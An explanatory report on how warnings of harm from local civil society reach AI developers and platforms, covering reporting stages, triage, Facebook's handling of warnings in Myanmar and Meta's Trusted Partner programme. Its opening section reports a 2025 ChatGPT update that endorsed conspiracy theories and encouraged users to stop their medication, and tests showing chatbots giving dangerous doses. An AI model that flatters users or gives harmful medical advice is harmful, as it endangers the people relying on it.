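# How AI Developers Receive and Act on Harm Warnings from Local Civil Society

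## How a harm warning travels from a community to a developer

A harm warning is a message to a company that its AI system or online platform is hurting people or is likely to. Users, nurses, journalists, helplines, academic researchers and non-governmental organisations (NGOs) all send such warnings. A warning can affect an AI product only if it reaches the developer, the company that builds the model or product and can change how it behaves.

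Developers need these warnings because their own tests cover only part of what happens after release. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a study of twelve systems for reporting AI problems, argues that developers cannot find every critical flaw themselves, especially where people use a product in settings its makers did not foresee. In such reporting systems, a flaw is a behaviour that breaks a safety or security policy, whether or not it has hurt anyone yet. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2025) describes a case from April 2025, when OpenAI updated the model behind ChatGPT. Users complained online that the new version endorsed conspiracy theories and encouraged people to stop taking their medication, and OpenAI withdrew the update about a week later. The warning reached OpenAI because it spread on Twitter. A warning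 about a fault that affects only a small group and prompts no popular post would not reach the developer this way.

Local civil society consists of NGOs, community groups, researchers, journalists and helplines. They are well placed to hear about less noticeable faults because the people affected already come to them for help.

### Three kinds of warning

In a hypothetical example, many patients at a network of clinics in Kenya ask a chatbot about medicines, in Swahili, before they come in. One mother shows a nurse an answer that gives ten times the correct dose of a fever medicine for her baby. If the nurse sends the developer a screenshot, she is warning about a single harmful answer.

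Over the next month, staff at nine clinics ask the chatbot the same forty questions in Swahili and in English. They find eleven dangerous doses in the Swahili answers and one in the English answers, so the network can now report a pattern across many cases. Then the network learns that a phone company plans to build the chatbot into a free text-message service for rural mothers. Nobody has used the service yet, so a warning about it is a forecast of harm.

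A warning about a single answer needs one reviewer to check that answer. A warning about a pattern needs someone who can compare many answers, and a forecast needs someone with the authority to delay a launch before anyone has been harmed. The United Nations Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, a 2011 standard for companies, allow for all three kinds of warning. Under Principle 29, companies should run complaint channels for people who believe that a business is harming them or will harm them. According to its commentary, companies can also find systemic problems by studying trends in the complaints.

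Published tests resemble the Kenyan example but do not match it. *Safety That Does Not Transfer* (Gabriel, Olawuyi and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on matched questions about malaria, sickle cell disease and tuberculosis in English and in Hausa, a language of northern Nigeria and the Sahel. Two fluent Hausa speakers scored all 128 answers against Nigerian treatment guidelines, from 2 for a correct answer to −1 for an actively harmful one. Five small models, of the kind that run on a local computer, averaged 1.57 in English and −0.03 in Hausa. The one frontier model, from the most capable class, scored 2.00 in English and 1.75 in Hausa, and gave no harmful answer. The study is small, but the gap between the two classes of model is wide, and both raters found it independently.

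There is less evidence for Swahili. Kenya's AI safety institute, in its contribution to *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), described answers that mixed Swahili with English and answers based on a misreading of the question. *MAM-AI* (2026), which covers an AI medical assistant for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar, provides the closest evidence on doses. Among the answers that an automated judge flagged as dangerous, most of the real errors were doses wrong by a factor of about ten, contraindicated drugs and unsafe management. However, a second AI model determined which errors were real, and no clinician had yet confirmed its findings.

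Chatbots don't always give worse answers in languages they handle less well. *AI Chatbots as a source of Ramadan medication management advice* tested three chatbots on diabetes treatment during the fast and found harmful or guideline-contradicting content in 13.8% of Arabic answers and 8.0% of English ones, with no significant overall effect of language. Copilot did worse in Arabic, while ChatGPT did worse in English. A clinic that reports "chatbots get doses wrong in Swahili" therefore tells a developer little unless it names the product.

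### From noticing to acknowledgement

A warning passes through eight stages: noticing, finding a channel, submission, acknowledgement, triage, decision, fix and reply. It can stop at any of them.

Harmful errors are hard to notice because an answer with the wrong dose can read as fluently as a correct one. Gabriel and colleagues point out that users without clinical knowledge are both the least able to catch such an error and the most likely to ask. In the Kenyan example, the warning exists only because a mother happened to show her phone to a nurse. Even people who notice something odd may doubt that it counts as harm when they cannot tell whether others have encountered it.

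The nurse then has to find the company's intake, meaning the forms, mailboxes, contacts and meetings through which it receives warnings. Longpre and colleagues found that many researchers who study AI flaws did not know about the reporting routes at OpenAI and Anthropic. Developers often have two or three addresses for different kinds of problem, which adds to the confusion. A clinic manager will probably do no better than these researchers. The team consulted 49 experts, mainly from North American and European organisations, so any account of the search from Kenya is largely guesswork.

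A submitted report may be out of scope, because several of the twelve systems accept only security vulnerabilities, which would exclude a wrong dose of fever medicine. The forms range from 7 to 53 fields. Reporters want few questions, while the staff who receive reports want enough detail to reproduce the fault. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need the model, its version, the location and the route by which the user reached it, such as a website or another company's app. Most forms ask only for the model's name. The Kenyan nurse may not know even that if the mother used a messaging service that another firm had built on the model. The nurse also holds a patient's health details, and only three of the twelve systems let a reporter stay anonymous.

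Acknowledgement is the company's confirmation that it has received the report, at best with a case number and a date for the next step. An automatic receipt shows little more than that the report was delivered. Without any receipt, the clinics cannot tell whether the report is in a slow queue or in a mailbox nobody checks, so they cannot judge when to escalate the warning to someone with more authority inside or outside the company.

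### Triage and the arithmetic of two queues

Triage means sorting incoming warnings by seriousness, credibility and urgency, and deciding who handles each. The usual problem is volume. The maintainers of curl, a widely used open-source tool for transferring data, closed their paid programme for security reports on 1 February 2026 after a flood of junk submissions, as its lead developer recounts in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026). When the project returned to the reporting platform HackerOne in March, volume rose again, but so did quality. Overload also does less visible damage. Stanford researchers wrote in Lawfare that American police who handle tips about online child exploitation felt ill equipped to rank them, and believed that they spent time on weak reports while overlooking some that mattered.

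A hypothetical example shows why companies set up priority channels. Suppose a company runs a public queue and a partner queue open only to organisations it has admitted, as Meta does with its Trusted Partners. One in a hundred public reports is serious, compared with one in two partner reports. If every review takes ten minutes, reviewers spend an average of 1,000 minutes on the public queue for each serious report they find, and 20 minutes on the partner queue.

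| Per week | Public queue | Partner queue |
|---|---|---|
| Reports received | 50,000 | 200 |
| Serious reports | 500 | 100 |
| Time to review the whole queue | 8,333 hours | 33 hours |
| Reports read per serious case | 100 | 2 |
| Review time per serious case | 16.7 hours | 20 minutes |

An hour of reviewing the partner queue turns up fifty times as many serious cases as an hour of reviewing the public queue, so a company short of staff ought to read the partner queue first. However, 500 of the 600 serious cases are in the public queue.

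Suppose the company has twenty reviewers working forty hours a week, enough to read 4,800 reports. If they draw at random from both queues together, they reach about 57 serious cases. If they clear the partner queue first, which takes 33 hours of reviewer time, and spend the rest on the public queue, they reach 146, more than twice as many. That still leaves 454 serious reports unread, all from people without partner status.

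Once reviewers have emptied the partner queue, giving partners more priority has no effect, so further gains have to come from public reports. Suppose a quick first sort picks out 5,000 public reports that contain 400 of the 500 serious ones. Finding each serious case among them now takes about two hours, and the same twenty people reach 468 of the 600 serious cases in total. The sort passed over 100 of the 132 they miss, and if the sorting software processes Swahili poorly, Swahili reports will be over-represented among those 100.

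Grouping similar reports also helps. Reading three hundred reports of the same wrong dose one at a time takes fifty hours, but a reviewer who sees them grouped can read a handful and treat the number of reports as evidence. Dai and colleagues contrast two American public systems. The system for vaccine side effects searches for vaccines that are reported abnormally often, and has found real side effects that way. The consumer finance complaints database forwards each complaint to the bank concerned, which must respond but could answer every complaint without noticing what they have in common. Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement or legislation that has followed from patterns in that database.

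Real queues differ less than the invented ones. The Internet Watch Foundation's *Where Our Reports Come From* gives 2025 figures for a British hotline that assesses reports of child sexual abuse images. Its analysts acted on 15% of 153,485 reports from external sources. They acted on 61% of 2,078 reports from two services through which children report images of themselves, one of them an Indian helpline called Meri Trustline, and on about 11% of 8,374 reports from the portals that serve countries without a hotline. Often the image had already gone or someone else had reported it first, so a low share does not mean the reporters were careless. Counting correct duplicates raises the external figure to 25%. The analysts also value public reports because a sudden rise in reports about one website can be the first sign that an abuse is spreading, which these percentages don't measure.

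A priority channel is useful, but how much it helps a community depends on who has access. If the Kenyan network has none, the findings from its month of testing at nine clinics go into the public queue as one report among 50,000. A partner organisation with access could submit the findings for it, so reviewers would find the serious cases quickly. But the partner's staff would then have to sort the reports, which still takes ten minutes each, and they may have no funding for this work.

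These calculations depend on reviewers agreeing about what is serious, and the two Hausa speakers in the study by Gabriel and colleagues often disagreed. Nearly all of their 22 disagreements about harm concerned garbled or evasive replies to an emergency. One rater counted the failure to send a patient to hospital as harm and the other did not. The share of the small models' Hausa answers counted as harmful fell from 38% on the raw flags to 25% after the researchers settled the disputes with a written rule.

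### Decision, fix and reply

A triage reviewer can rarely change a model, so a serious warning has to go to people who can. They may decline to act for good or bad reasons. The fault may seem rare, the repair might make the product worse for others, or the wrong answer may have come from another firm's app. A chatbot can also answer the same question differently each time, so an engineer who tries the nurse's question once may well get the correct dose and close the case. An engineer who doesn't read Swahili can't judge the answer.

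If the company decides to act, it has to change the model, a filter around it or the product itself, because the chatbot produces the wrong dose afresh whenever someone asks. A social media platform can simply delete a harmful post, and the person who reported it can reload the page to check that it has gone. The OECD, an organisation of 38 mostly wealthy countries, lists the main options for AI developers in its 2026 due diligence guidance on responsible AI: further training, filters on outputs, limits on features or uses, and suspension of the system.

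Each option has drawbacks for the Kenyan clinics. Training the model on correct Swahili doses takes time and can disrupt its other answers. A filter that refers everyone who asks a dosing question in Swahili to a clinic would work sooner, but it would also block correct answers, and some patients live a day's travel from a clinic. Anyone who runs a downloaded copy of a model on their own machine won't benefit from a repaired version until they install it.

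Whether a developer has acted on a warning is also much harder to check. Suppose the chatbot gives the wrong dose one time in ten. A nurse who repeats the question five times has a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of getting five correct answers even if the developer has done nothing. She would need 29 correct answers in a row before the chance of getting them from an unrepaired chatbot fell below 5%. Even then, she could not tell a deliberate fix from a side effect of a routine update unless the company said what it had changed and when.

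Companies do not always say whether a warning led them to change anything. In 2020 and 2021 Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, gathered reports from YouTube users about videos they regretted watching. According to Dai and colleagues, the study traced a disproportionate share of those videos to YouTube's recommendations and found the problem worst for non-English speakers. YouTube responded in public statements but never disclosed whether it had changed its algorithm.

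In the last stage, the company tells the reporter what it decided and why. Companies can easily skip this reply because by then they have what they needed from the reporter. But the clinics need it to decide whether to keep warning patients about the chatbot, and only they can tell the developer if its fix has missed the dangerous cases. If they hear nothing, they will also conclude that their month of testing was wasted.

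### Principle 31 as a yardstick

The UN's Guiding Principles include a test for complaint channels of this kind, which the UN calls grievance mechanisms. The Principles do not bind companies in law, but the OECD guidance refers AI companies to them for what makes such a mechanism effective. Principle 31 sets eight criteria, the last of them only for channels that a company helps to run:

- Legitimate: the people it serves trust it, and somebody answers for its fair conduct.
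- Accessible: those people know it exists, and get help with any barrier to using it.
- Predictable: the procedure is public, with a rough time for each stage and a clear account of possible outcomes.
- Equitable: complainants have reasonable access to the information, advice and expertise they need to take part on fair terms.
- Transparent: the channel keeps complainants informed of progress and publishes enough about its performance to earn confidence.
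- Rights-compatible: outcomes and remedies accord with internationally recognised human rights.
- A source of continuous learning: the operator uses past complaints to improve the channel and prevent further harm.
- Based on engagement and dialogue: the company consults the people it serves on the channel's design and performance, and settles complaints by talking with them.

The United Nations commentary lists language, literacy, cost and fear of reprisal among the barriers to access. A form that anyone can fill in, in any language, makes triage harder because it brings in more reports and probably a smaller share of serious ones. A partner queue may be quick and predictable for its members but inaccessible to everyone else. The criterion on dialogue is the most demanding for a developer. According to the commentary, a company cannot legitimately be the subject of a complaint and also decide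 its outcome alone, and an independent third party should rule on complaints that need a ruling. In the process described above, the developer decides alone at every stage from triage to reply.

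## Facebook in Myanmar: years of warnings before 2018

Between 2012 and 2017, activists and researchers in Myanmar repeatedly told Facebook (now Meta) that people were using its platform to spread hatred of Muslims and that mass violence could follow. In August 2017 the army began a campaign of killing, rape and arson against the Rohingya, a Muslim minority in the western state of Rakhine. More than 700,000 of them fled to Bangladesh.

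Four investigations later examined Facebook's part in this. A United Nations fact-finding mission reported in 2018. Reuters' *Why Facebook is losing the war on hate speech in Myanmar* (2018) covers the company's Burmese-language moderation. Facebook commissioned the consultancy BSR to produce the *Human Rights Impact Assessment* (2018). Amnesty International's *The Social Atrocity* (2022) contains the fullest list of the warnings.

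### What people told Facebook, and when

In 2012 only 1.1% of people in Myanmar used the internet. A year later the government opened the telephone market to foreign companies, the price of a SIM card fell from over $200 to as little as $2, and phone operators let customers use Facebook without paying for data. By 2015 Facebook had 7.3 million active users in Myanmar, and many of them used no other site. Clashes in Rakhine had killed scores of people in 2012, so the first warnings reached Facebook before most of its users in Myanmar had signed up.

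The table combines the accounts of Amnesty International and Reuters. "None known" means that neither reports a specific response.

| Date | Who warned | Whom they reached | What they said | What Facebook did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nov 2012, Oct 2013 | Htaike Htaike Aung of MIDO, a local technology NGO | Policy executives at two international conferences | Hate speech was spreading on the platform | None known |
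| Nov 2013 | Aela Callan, an Australian film-maker studying at Stanford | Elliott Schrage, vice president of communications and public policy | The company should take hate speech in Myanmar seriously | Referred her to its internet access project and two officials |
| Mar 2014 | Matt Schissler, a researcher in Yangon | Six employees, on a call | Users were posting dehumanising language, doctored photos and false rumours | Discussed better reporting tools; a private group for activists and staff followed in April |
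| July 2014 | NGO workers | Staff in the private group | Rumours were raising tension in Mandalay | No reply before or during the riots |
| Mar 2015 | Schissler | More than a dozen employees at headquarters | Posts were getting people killed, and genocide was a real possibility | None known |
| May 2015 | David Madden, founder of Phandeeyar, a Yangon technology hub | About a dozen employees, and others by video | Facebook could become what radio had been in the Rwandan genocide | None known |
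| Sept 2015 | Several local groups | A senior representative visiting Myanmar | The company was not enforcing its rules | None known |
| Nov 2016 | A local digital rights activist | A senior representative visiting Myanmar | Facebook could contribute to mass violence | None known |
| Jan 2017 | Madden, Victoire Rio of Phandeeyar and another activist | Company representatives at headquarters | The systems for removing dangerous posts did not work | None known |
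| June 2017 | Rio and local groups | A visiting delegation | Myanmar needed an emergency channel | Told them to use the ordinary report button |

Most of these accounts come from the people who gave the warnings, some of whom spoke years later. However, Reuters saw emails between Callan and Schrage and messages from the private group. Mia Garlick, Facebook's director of Asia Pacific policy, told Reuters that the company had been "too slow to respond to the concerns raised" by civil society and academics. There is little doubt that the warnings reached Facebook, but it is much less clear what happened to them inside the company. When Amnesty asked in 2022 what Facebook had done before 2017 to stop its algorithms amplifying hatred, Meta declined to say, citing litigation.

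Facebook sometimes acted on warnings about single posts or pages. It removed a page whose Burmese name included a promise to "genocide all of the Muslims" after activists pointed it out. It took much longer to act on a photo of an aid worker in Rakhine, which someone had posted with a comment calling him a traitor to the nation. An activist reported the photo, and Facebook answered that it broke no rules. After six weeks of complaints in the private group, an employee explained that the activist had reported the photo but not the comment above it. Facebook eventually removed the photo.

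Facebook employees listened to forecasts of harm but made no visible decision in response. Over lunch after Schissler's talk in 2015, one employee asked him whether the platform could contribute to a genocide. Madden left his talk two months later believing the audience had taken him seriously.

Two people died in riots in Mandalay in July 2014. NGO workers who had contacted Facebook had still heard nothing back when the government blocked the site on the third day. Schissler then asked a company contact about the block and got an immediate answer. Facebook may have cared more about its access to the market than about the deaths, but one quick reply is weak evidence of that, since staff could quickly confirm a block, whereas judging a rumour took someone who could read Burmese.

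In June 2017, two months before the army's campaign, Rio told the visiting delegation that the reporting system was failing in emergencies. A Facebook employee replied that the report button was the fastest route and took six hours on average. When Rio and her colleagues tested it, most of the posts they reported took more than 48 hours to get a response, if they got one at all, and many responses came within minutes of the 48-hour mark. Both figures could be true if six hours was a worldwide average and Burmese reports took far longer, but the company has never published the data needed to check this.

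### The Messenger chain letters

In September 2017, while the army was driving out the Rohingya, two chain letters spread across Myanmar on Facebook Messenger. One told Buddhists that Muslims would attack on 11 September, and the other warned Muslims of an attack by Buddhist nationalists on the same day, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Groups in Myanmar fire back at Zuckerberg*. The following April, Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, described the episode as a success in an interview with the news site Vox, saying the company's systems had detected and stopped the messages.

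The interview surprised the people who had reported the messages. In an open letter to Zuckerberg dated 5 April, six Myanmar civil society organizations (2018), including MIDO and Phandeeyar, wrote, "We believe your system, in this case, was us". They had found the messages and emailed Facebook staff on Saturday 9 September, three days after the messages began circulating. The messages caused widespread fear and at least three violent incidents, though no bloodshed.

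The groups made four criticisms. Facebook relied too heavily on outsiders, since Messenger had no reporting function in Myanmar and the company had apparently missed a pattern of strangers sending identical messages to large numbers of people. It had no proper emergency procedure, so the warning got through only because one activist spoke confident English and knew senior staff. It had local groups talk to its policy team, but they needed the engineers and data analysts who could trace repeat offenders and remove duplicate posts. It was also secretive. Seven months later, the groups still did not know what Facebook had done about the messages, and Facebook had not answered many of the points in their December briefing.

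According to the dates in the letter, the warning reached Zuckerberg just over four days after the messages began. The groups sent their email on about the third day, so the escalation itself took little more than a day. Most of the delay came before anyone at Facebook knew, because recipients could not report the messages from inside Messenger. The escalation also took effort. *Zuckerberg Was Called Out Over Myanmar Violence. Here’s His Apology* (Roose and Mozur, 2018) describes activists barraging employees with appeals until the company stepped in.

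A Facebook spokesperson told AFP (2018) that the company was sorry Zuckerberg had not made clearer that civil society groups reported the messages first. Zuckerberg wrote to the groups the day after their letter. According to the full text in BuzzFeed News' *Mark Zuckerberg Sent An Apology Letter About Myanmar*, he apologised for not being clear enough about their role and said he had meant to highlight the artificial intelligence Facebook was building to find abusive content before users flagged it. He promised easier reporting in Messenger and said Facebook had added "dozens" of Burmese-language reviewers and a product team for Myanmar.

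The groups called this "grossly insufficient". In a second letter, which The New York Times printed, they complained that Zuckerberg had listed inputs, while they cared about performance. They asked how many reports Facebook received from Myanmar, what share led to removals, how long reviews took, what share of reviews took more than 48 hours, and how many reviewers could read the language. The answers would have helped them judge whether reporting was worth their time. Six months later, BSR was still recommending that Facebook publish a Myanmar version of its enforcement report.

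### Why the warnings changed so little

The shortage of Burmese speakers is the best-established cause. In 2014, Facebook had one Burmese-speaking reviewer, a contractor in Dublin, according to employee messages that Reuters reviewed. An outsourcing firm in Manila handled other Myanmar content, but its reviewers spoke English, and one recalled passing hate speech cases back to Facebook because nobody could read them. By 2015 there were about four Burmese-speaking reviewers, or one for every 1.8 million users in Myanmar.

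Sources differ on how many Burmese-speaking reviewers Facebook had in 2018. A book cited by Amnesty counts five Burmese speakers in April. Reuters found three on Facebook's own staff in Dublin that month, and about 60 people reviewing Myanmar content at a contractor's office in Kuala Lumpur in June. The count of five may leave out contractors. Even 60 reviewers meant only one for every 300,000 users in Myanmar. According to The New York Times, Phandeeyar's chief executive, Jes Petersen, calculated that Facebook would need about 800 reviewers to match its ratio in Germany, where the law required close attention to hate speech.

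Software did little to make up the shortfall. A company official told Reuters that Facebook's detection systems struggled with Burmese because of the way fonts render the script. In August 2018 its translation tool translated a post urging readers to kill every Muslim they saw in Myanmar as "I shouldn't have a rainbow in Myanmar." For some years the forms for reporting a post were in English, which most people in the country do not speak. When the Myanmar government began sending reports in 2014, it had to translate them into English first.

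Because Facebook had so little capacity to handle reports, getting a post removed depended on knowing someone at the company. Even the UN mission could not get a dangerous post removed through the official channel. Its account, which Amnesty International reproduces, describes a post that called a human rights defender a national traitor for allegedly cooperating with the mission's investigators. Commenters called for his death. The mission reported the post four times, and each time Facebook replied that it broke no rules. The mission also wrote to an official email address and got no answer. The post came down several weeks later, after a contact at Facebook intervened, but months afterwards the mission found at least 16 copies still online.

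People without contacts at Facebook had less success with their reports. Six Rohingya refugees told Amnesty that Facebook had ignored their reports or found no violation, and one of them said he had reported posts more than 100 times since 2014 without result. Six interviews are too few to establish a rejection rate, but they are consistent with the UN mission's experience and with Rio's test.

People with personal contacts at Facebook also ended up doing unpaid work for the company. One interviewee told BSR that at times Facebook seemed to have "outsourced the job to us", though local groups lacked the resources to do it. The private Facebook group began as a place for consultation, but activists came to use it to report emergencies because they could find no other channel, and nobody was obliged to answer. Meta's later Trusted Partner programme gives selected organisations a formal channel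 for such reports.

The lack of a local office is harder to assess. Facebook had no staff in Myanmar, and most of the people BSR consulted wanted some there. Others feared that the government could threaten employees or seize equipment to force the company to remove posts or hand over data. BSR doubted whether Facebook could have banned the army's commanders in August 2018 if it had had staff in the country. Reviewers in a nearby country would have provided much of the necessary language skill and local knowledge without that risk.

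Callan reached a vice president, Schrage, in 2013, so the warnings did not fail simply because they stopped at junior staff. But Schrage ran communications and public policy, and Callan told Reuters that none of the people he referred her to could fix the problem. Almost everyone the activists met over the next four years worked in policy or a related team. A policy manager could pass on a complaint about a post, but acting on a warning that the platform might contribute to genocide required decisions about hiring, engineering and growth. No investigation has identified anyone at Facebook who was responsible for making those decisions for Myanmar.

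Amnesty argues that better moderation would not have been enough, because Facebook's algorithms promoted whatever drew the strongest reactions. In one of its few early responses to the activists, Facebook released stickers after the Mandalay riots for a local campaign called Panzagar, or "flower speech", so that users could answer hateful posts with messages such as "Think before you share". An activist who worked on the campaign said the algorithms counted each sticker as a sign that people were enjoying the post, and showed it to more of them. This claim rests on one person's account. Internal documents support Amnesty's broader argument, though most date from after 2017. In 2020, for instance, staff found that automatic recommendations had produced 70% of the views of a video by Wirathu, an anti-Rohingya monk.

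How much Facebook contributed to the killing can only be inferred. The UN mission called the role of social media significant and asked for an independent investigation of its extent. Amnesty concluded that Meta contributed substantially to the abuses. BSR wrote that the relationship between posts and offline harm was "not fully understood". BSR had consulted about 60 people, but Facebook paid for the work and BSR did not audit the company's records. Opinio Juris' *Human rights impact assessment in Myanmar* (2018) called BSR's report "anodyne", and Amnesty points out that the report's section on discrimination never mentions the Rohingya. Nobody can show that acting on the warnings would have stopped the army, which had its own reasons to attack, but Facebook could still have removed posts calling for murder.

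### What Facebook admitted and changed

When BSR's report came out in November 2018, Facebook summarised its conclusion in *Facebook actions to prevent misuse of its platform in Myanmar* (Warofka, 2018): before 2018, "we weren’t doing enough" to prevent people from using the platform to incite violence. Facebook agreed that it "can and should do more".

By then Facebook had made several changes. It removed Wirathu's page in January 2018. In July it began deleting false information that could contribute to violence, instead of only showing it to fewer people. In August, a year after the campaign against the Rohingya began, it banned 20 individuals and organisations, including the army's commander-in-chief, Min Aung Hlaing. According to BSR, Facebook had 60 Myanmar-language reviewers that month, with at least 100 due by the end of the year. Facebook (2018) also promised to preserve data for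 investigators from the accounts it had removed.

Facebook measured its progress mainly by the share of removed hate speech that it had found before anyone reported it. That share rose from 13% in the last quarter of 2017 to 52% in the second quarter of 2018, so Facebook was relying less on outside reports to find the posts it removed. But the measure did not count posts that Facebook missed. In August 2018, Reuters and researchers at Berkeley found more than 1,000 posts, comments and images attacking the Rohingya or other Muslims still online, some of them six years old.

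Local activists later told Amnesty International that Facebook had become better at working with them and, in some respects, at moderation. In March 2022 the campaign group Global Witness submitted eight advertisements in Burmese containing hate speech taken from the UN mission's reports, and Facebook accepted all eight. This tested how Facebook screens advertisements, not how it handles reports of harmful content, so the result does not contradict the activists.

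### Rohingya claims against the company

On 19 November 2026 the International Court of Justice held, by nine votes to six, that Myanmar had committed genocide against the Rohingya. The judges examined 43 Facebook pages that the military ran or had links to, and counted the military's hate speech campaign as circumstantial evidence of genocidal intent (Solomon, 2026, *The ICJ Has Ruled on Myanmar's Genocide. What About Facebook?*). By fourteen votes to one, they rejected the claim that the posts themselves amounted to direct and public incitement to genocide. The court hears only disputes between states, so it made no finding about Meta.

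In 2020 Rohingya youth groups in the Bangladeshi camps also directly asked Facebook to fund a $1 million education project. Facebook refused in February 2021, saying it "doesn’t directly engage in philanthropic activities", although the groups had asked for a remedy, not charity. They then complained under the OECD's guidelines for multinational companies, and officials were still considering the complaint in August 2022. Lawyers for Rohingya claimants began parallel legal actions in Britain and the United States in December 2021, seeking $150 billion.

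The trial court dismissed the American case because the claimants had sued after the two-year deadline. On 28 April 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal, but based its decision on Section 230, the US law that shields online services from liability as publishers of what their users post. Goldman notes in *Ninth Circuit Panel Goes Out of Its Way to Question Section 230* that all three judges nevertheless urged the full court to reconsider how broadly it reads that law. The claimants asked for such a rehearing and Meta opposed it, according to Law360's *Meta Says 9th Circ. Needn't Revisit Facebook Genocide Ruling*. A win on Section 230 would not by itself revive the case, because the ruling on the deadline would still stand.

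The claimants also pointed out that Facebook had offered no reporting function in their own language. Earlier case law leaves some room to sue over a defective system for reporting abuse. But the claimants raised the point only once in their opening brief and did not explain how Section 230 affected it, so the judges treated it as forfeited. They did not decide whether a company can be liable for giving people a reporting tool they cannot read.

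## Meta's Trusted Partner programme: a priority channel measured from both sides

Activists in Myanmar relied on personal contacts at Facebook. Since at least 2018, Meta has also offered selected organisations a priority channel, the Trusted Partner programme. In *Bringing local context to our global standards* (2023), Meta reported over 400 partners in 113 countries, including Tech4Peace in Iraq and Defy Hate Now in South Sudan.

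Internews is an international non-profit that supports independent media and is itself a Trusted Partner. For *Safety at Stake* (2023), it asked partners how long Meta took to answer them, and many described waits of months. Meta later published a median response time of about one day.

### Admission, filing and review

Meta alone decides who becomes a partner, whereas national authorities certify the EU's trusted flaggers. Meta told Internews in written answers in February 2023 that it looks for organisations that have monitored social media, want to learn its content rules and represent groups that suffer most from harmful content. They must be free of government control and normally non-profit, though Meta makes exceptions where the state restricts NGOs so severely that only businesses can register. A due diligence team checks each candidate's registration, press coverage, lawsuits and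 any sanctions. Meta formalised this process in 2019. It reopened admissions in 2022 after an 18-month freeze, and now reviews new partners three to six months after they join.

By February 2023 the programme had 465 partners in 122 countries, leaving 73 countries with none. Most countries in the programme have only one or two partners, so journalists, activists and aid groups who cannot reach Meta themselves often ask a partner to report for them.

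A partner can file a report by email or inside Facebook and Instagram. Reporting inside the apps requires a staff member to use a personal account, which many refuse to do for privacy and safety reasons. For email, Meta accepts only addresses it has registered in advance, and it allowed Internews six, although Internews reports on many countries. In 2023, nobody at Meta received emails sent from other addresses, and the senders got no error message. At one organisation, the only person with a registered address had left. A successor discovered this just before an election, too late to complete Meta's training properly.

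Reports go to an escalations team that works around the clock. Meta says that people, not software, assess them. Staff review anything that might cause imminent harm first, and in setting priorities they also consider the rule at issue and any conflict or upcoming election in the country. They consult a native speaker if the content is not in English, and a specialist if it may be harmful misinformation. They can send a case to the Content Policy team, which writes the rules, if the rules do not clearly cover a post or if the decision depends on whether it creates an imminent risk of violence. Meta may then remove or restore content, disable an account or hashtag, or alert other teams to a trend, and it tells the partner what it has done.

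Partners have a larger role in cases of harmful misinformation. Meta's policy is to remove false claims and untraceable rumours that expert partners judge likely to contribute directly to imminent violence. But Meta sometimes overrules them, and partners told Internews that they did not know who made the decision or what evidence would persuade that person. One partner reported posts that falsely called a man a member of ISIS, including a doctored photograph. Meta replied that the posts broke no rules. It removed them only after the man was murdered and the partner sent Meta a news article about his death.

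### What partners told Internews

Internews proposed a joint review of the programme in 2021. Meta agreed but withdrew in 2022, so Internews went ahead without it, using interviews, surveys and informal conversations. Twenty-four partners from every major region contributed, just over 5% of all partners, and Internews included its own experience. Internews could approach only organisations it already knew were partners, because Meta keeps the full list private for security reasons and declined to tell its partners about the review.

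Almost all the partners interviewed had waited more than a month for at least one response, and over a third had waited several months. Almost all had also sent reports that received only an automatic receipt. Internews itself filed a report on 21 June 2022 about incitement against LGBT people. Meta replied on 8 February 2023, 232 days later, that it had found no violation. Every partner who had used the channel had at some point used it to report something they believed would lead to imminent harm. Two had stopped reporting because the replies came so late or not at all.

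Ukraine was the exception. After the Russian invasion of February 2022, Meta usually answered partners there within 24 hours when they asked it to remove a post, and within 48 to 72 hours in harder cases, such as restoring an official page that occupying forces had taken over. Meta had been slower before the invasion. Partners in Ethiopia, where the war in Tigray killed far more civilians, sent similar reports through the same channel and regularly waited weeks or months. Internews concluded that Meta could answer quickly anywhere if it assigned enough staff. That is plausible, but Meta has not said how many people worked on Ukraine, so outsiders cannot estimate what the same service would cost elsewhere.

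Four years after Myanmar, knowing the right person at Meta still made a large difference, even for organisations with official priority. Outside Ukraine, the partners with the best results bypassed the channel and used WhatsApp or Signal to message Meta employees they knew. One partner's results improved sharply in 2022, when Meta appointed a new contact for the country who understood the local situation and chased up reports inside the company. Another partner read about layoffs at Meta and worried that if one particular employee left, its reports would get no response at all.

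Meta does not pay partners for reporting, although it says that since 2021 it has made donations to roughly half of those in Latin America, Asia, Africa and the Middle East. None of the partners interviewed had received one. Those who reported most often were running projects to monitor harmful content, funded by organisations such as the US aid agency USAID and the European Commission. One partner recalled a Meta employee explaining that the programme earned the company nothing, and compared it to a fire escape, which a building must have even though it earns nothing.

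Meta objected that the review's "small sample" did not give "a full or accurate picture of the program". This criticism is reasonable, since organisations close to Internews may differ from other partners, and people with complaints are often keener to take part. But Meta could have settled the matter, because it had the complete list of partners and a ticketing system that presumably recorded every response time. It declined to share even an average, citing data protection law, which would not normally prevent a company from publishing one.

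### Ignored alarms in Ethiopia

Tekendra Parmar, a reporter for the news site Insider, investigated how Meta handled reports from its partners in Ethiopia. Partners sometimes waited months for a response to posts they had flagged as urgent, according to *Content Moderation*, an Online Journalism Awards account of Parmar's work. Meta often left up hateful posts that named members of particular ethnic groups.

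One partner repeatedly alerted Meta to threatening posts about Meareg Amare, a Tigrayan chemistry professor. Meta failed to act, and in November 2021 Amare was murdered. His death is now the subject of a $1.6 billion lawsuit against Meta in Kenya. Kenya's High Court ruled in April 2025 that it had jurisdiction to hear the case, but the ruling did not address whether Meta was responsible. The partner's alerts could be important evidence about what Meta knew before the killing.

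Parmar and Internews separately found the same delays in Ethiopia. Neither could establish how common these delays were across the programme, and Meta published nothing about this until the Oversight Board asked it to.

### The Haitian police station video

In May 2023 a Facebook user posted a video of people in Haiti trying to break into a police station cell that held a suspected gang member. Someone in the video calls for a lynching. A Trusted Partner reported the video 11 days after it appeared. Meta assessed the risk of real-world harm and removed the video eight days after the report.

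The Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions, agreed that the video broke the rule against inciting violence. But it concluded that Meta should have left the video up as newsworthy after such a delay. In December 2023 it recommended that Meta assess how promptly and effectively it responds to partners, especially where Meta has few tools of its own for finding harmful content.

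The video had been online for 11 days when the partner reported it, so even an immediate removal would probably have come too late to affect the attack. A priority channel shortens only the wait after a report. Where Meta's own detection is weak, the time before the report may matter more.
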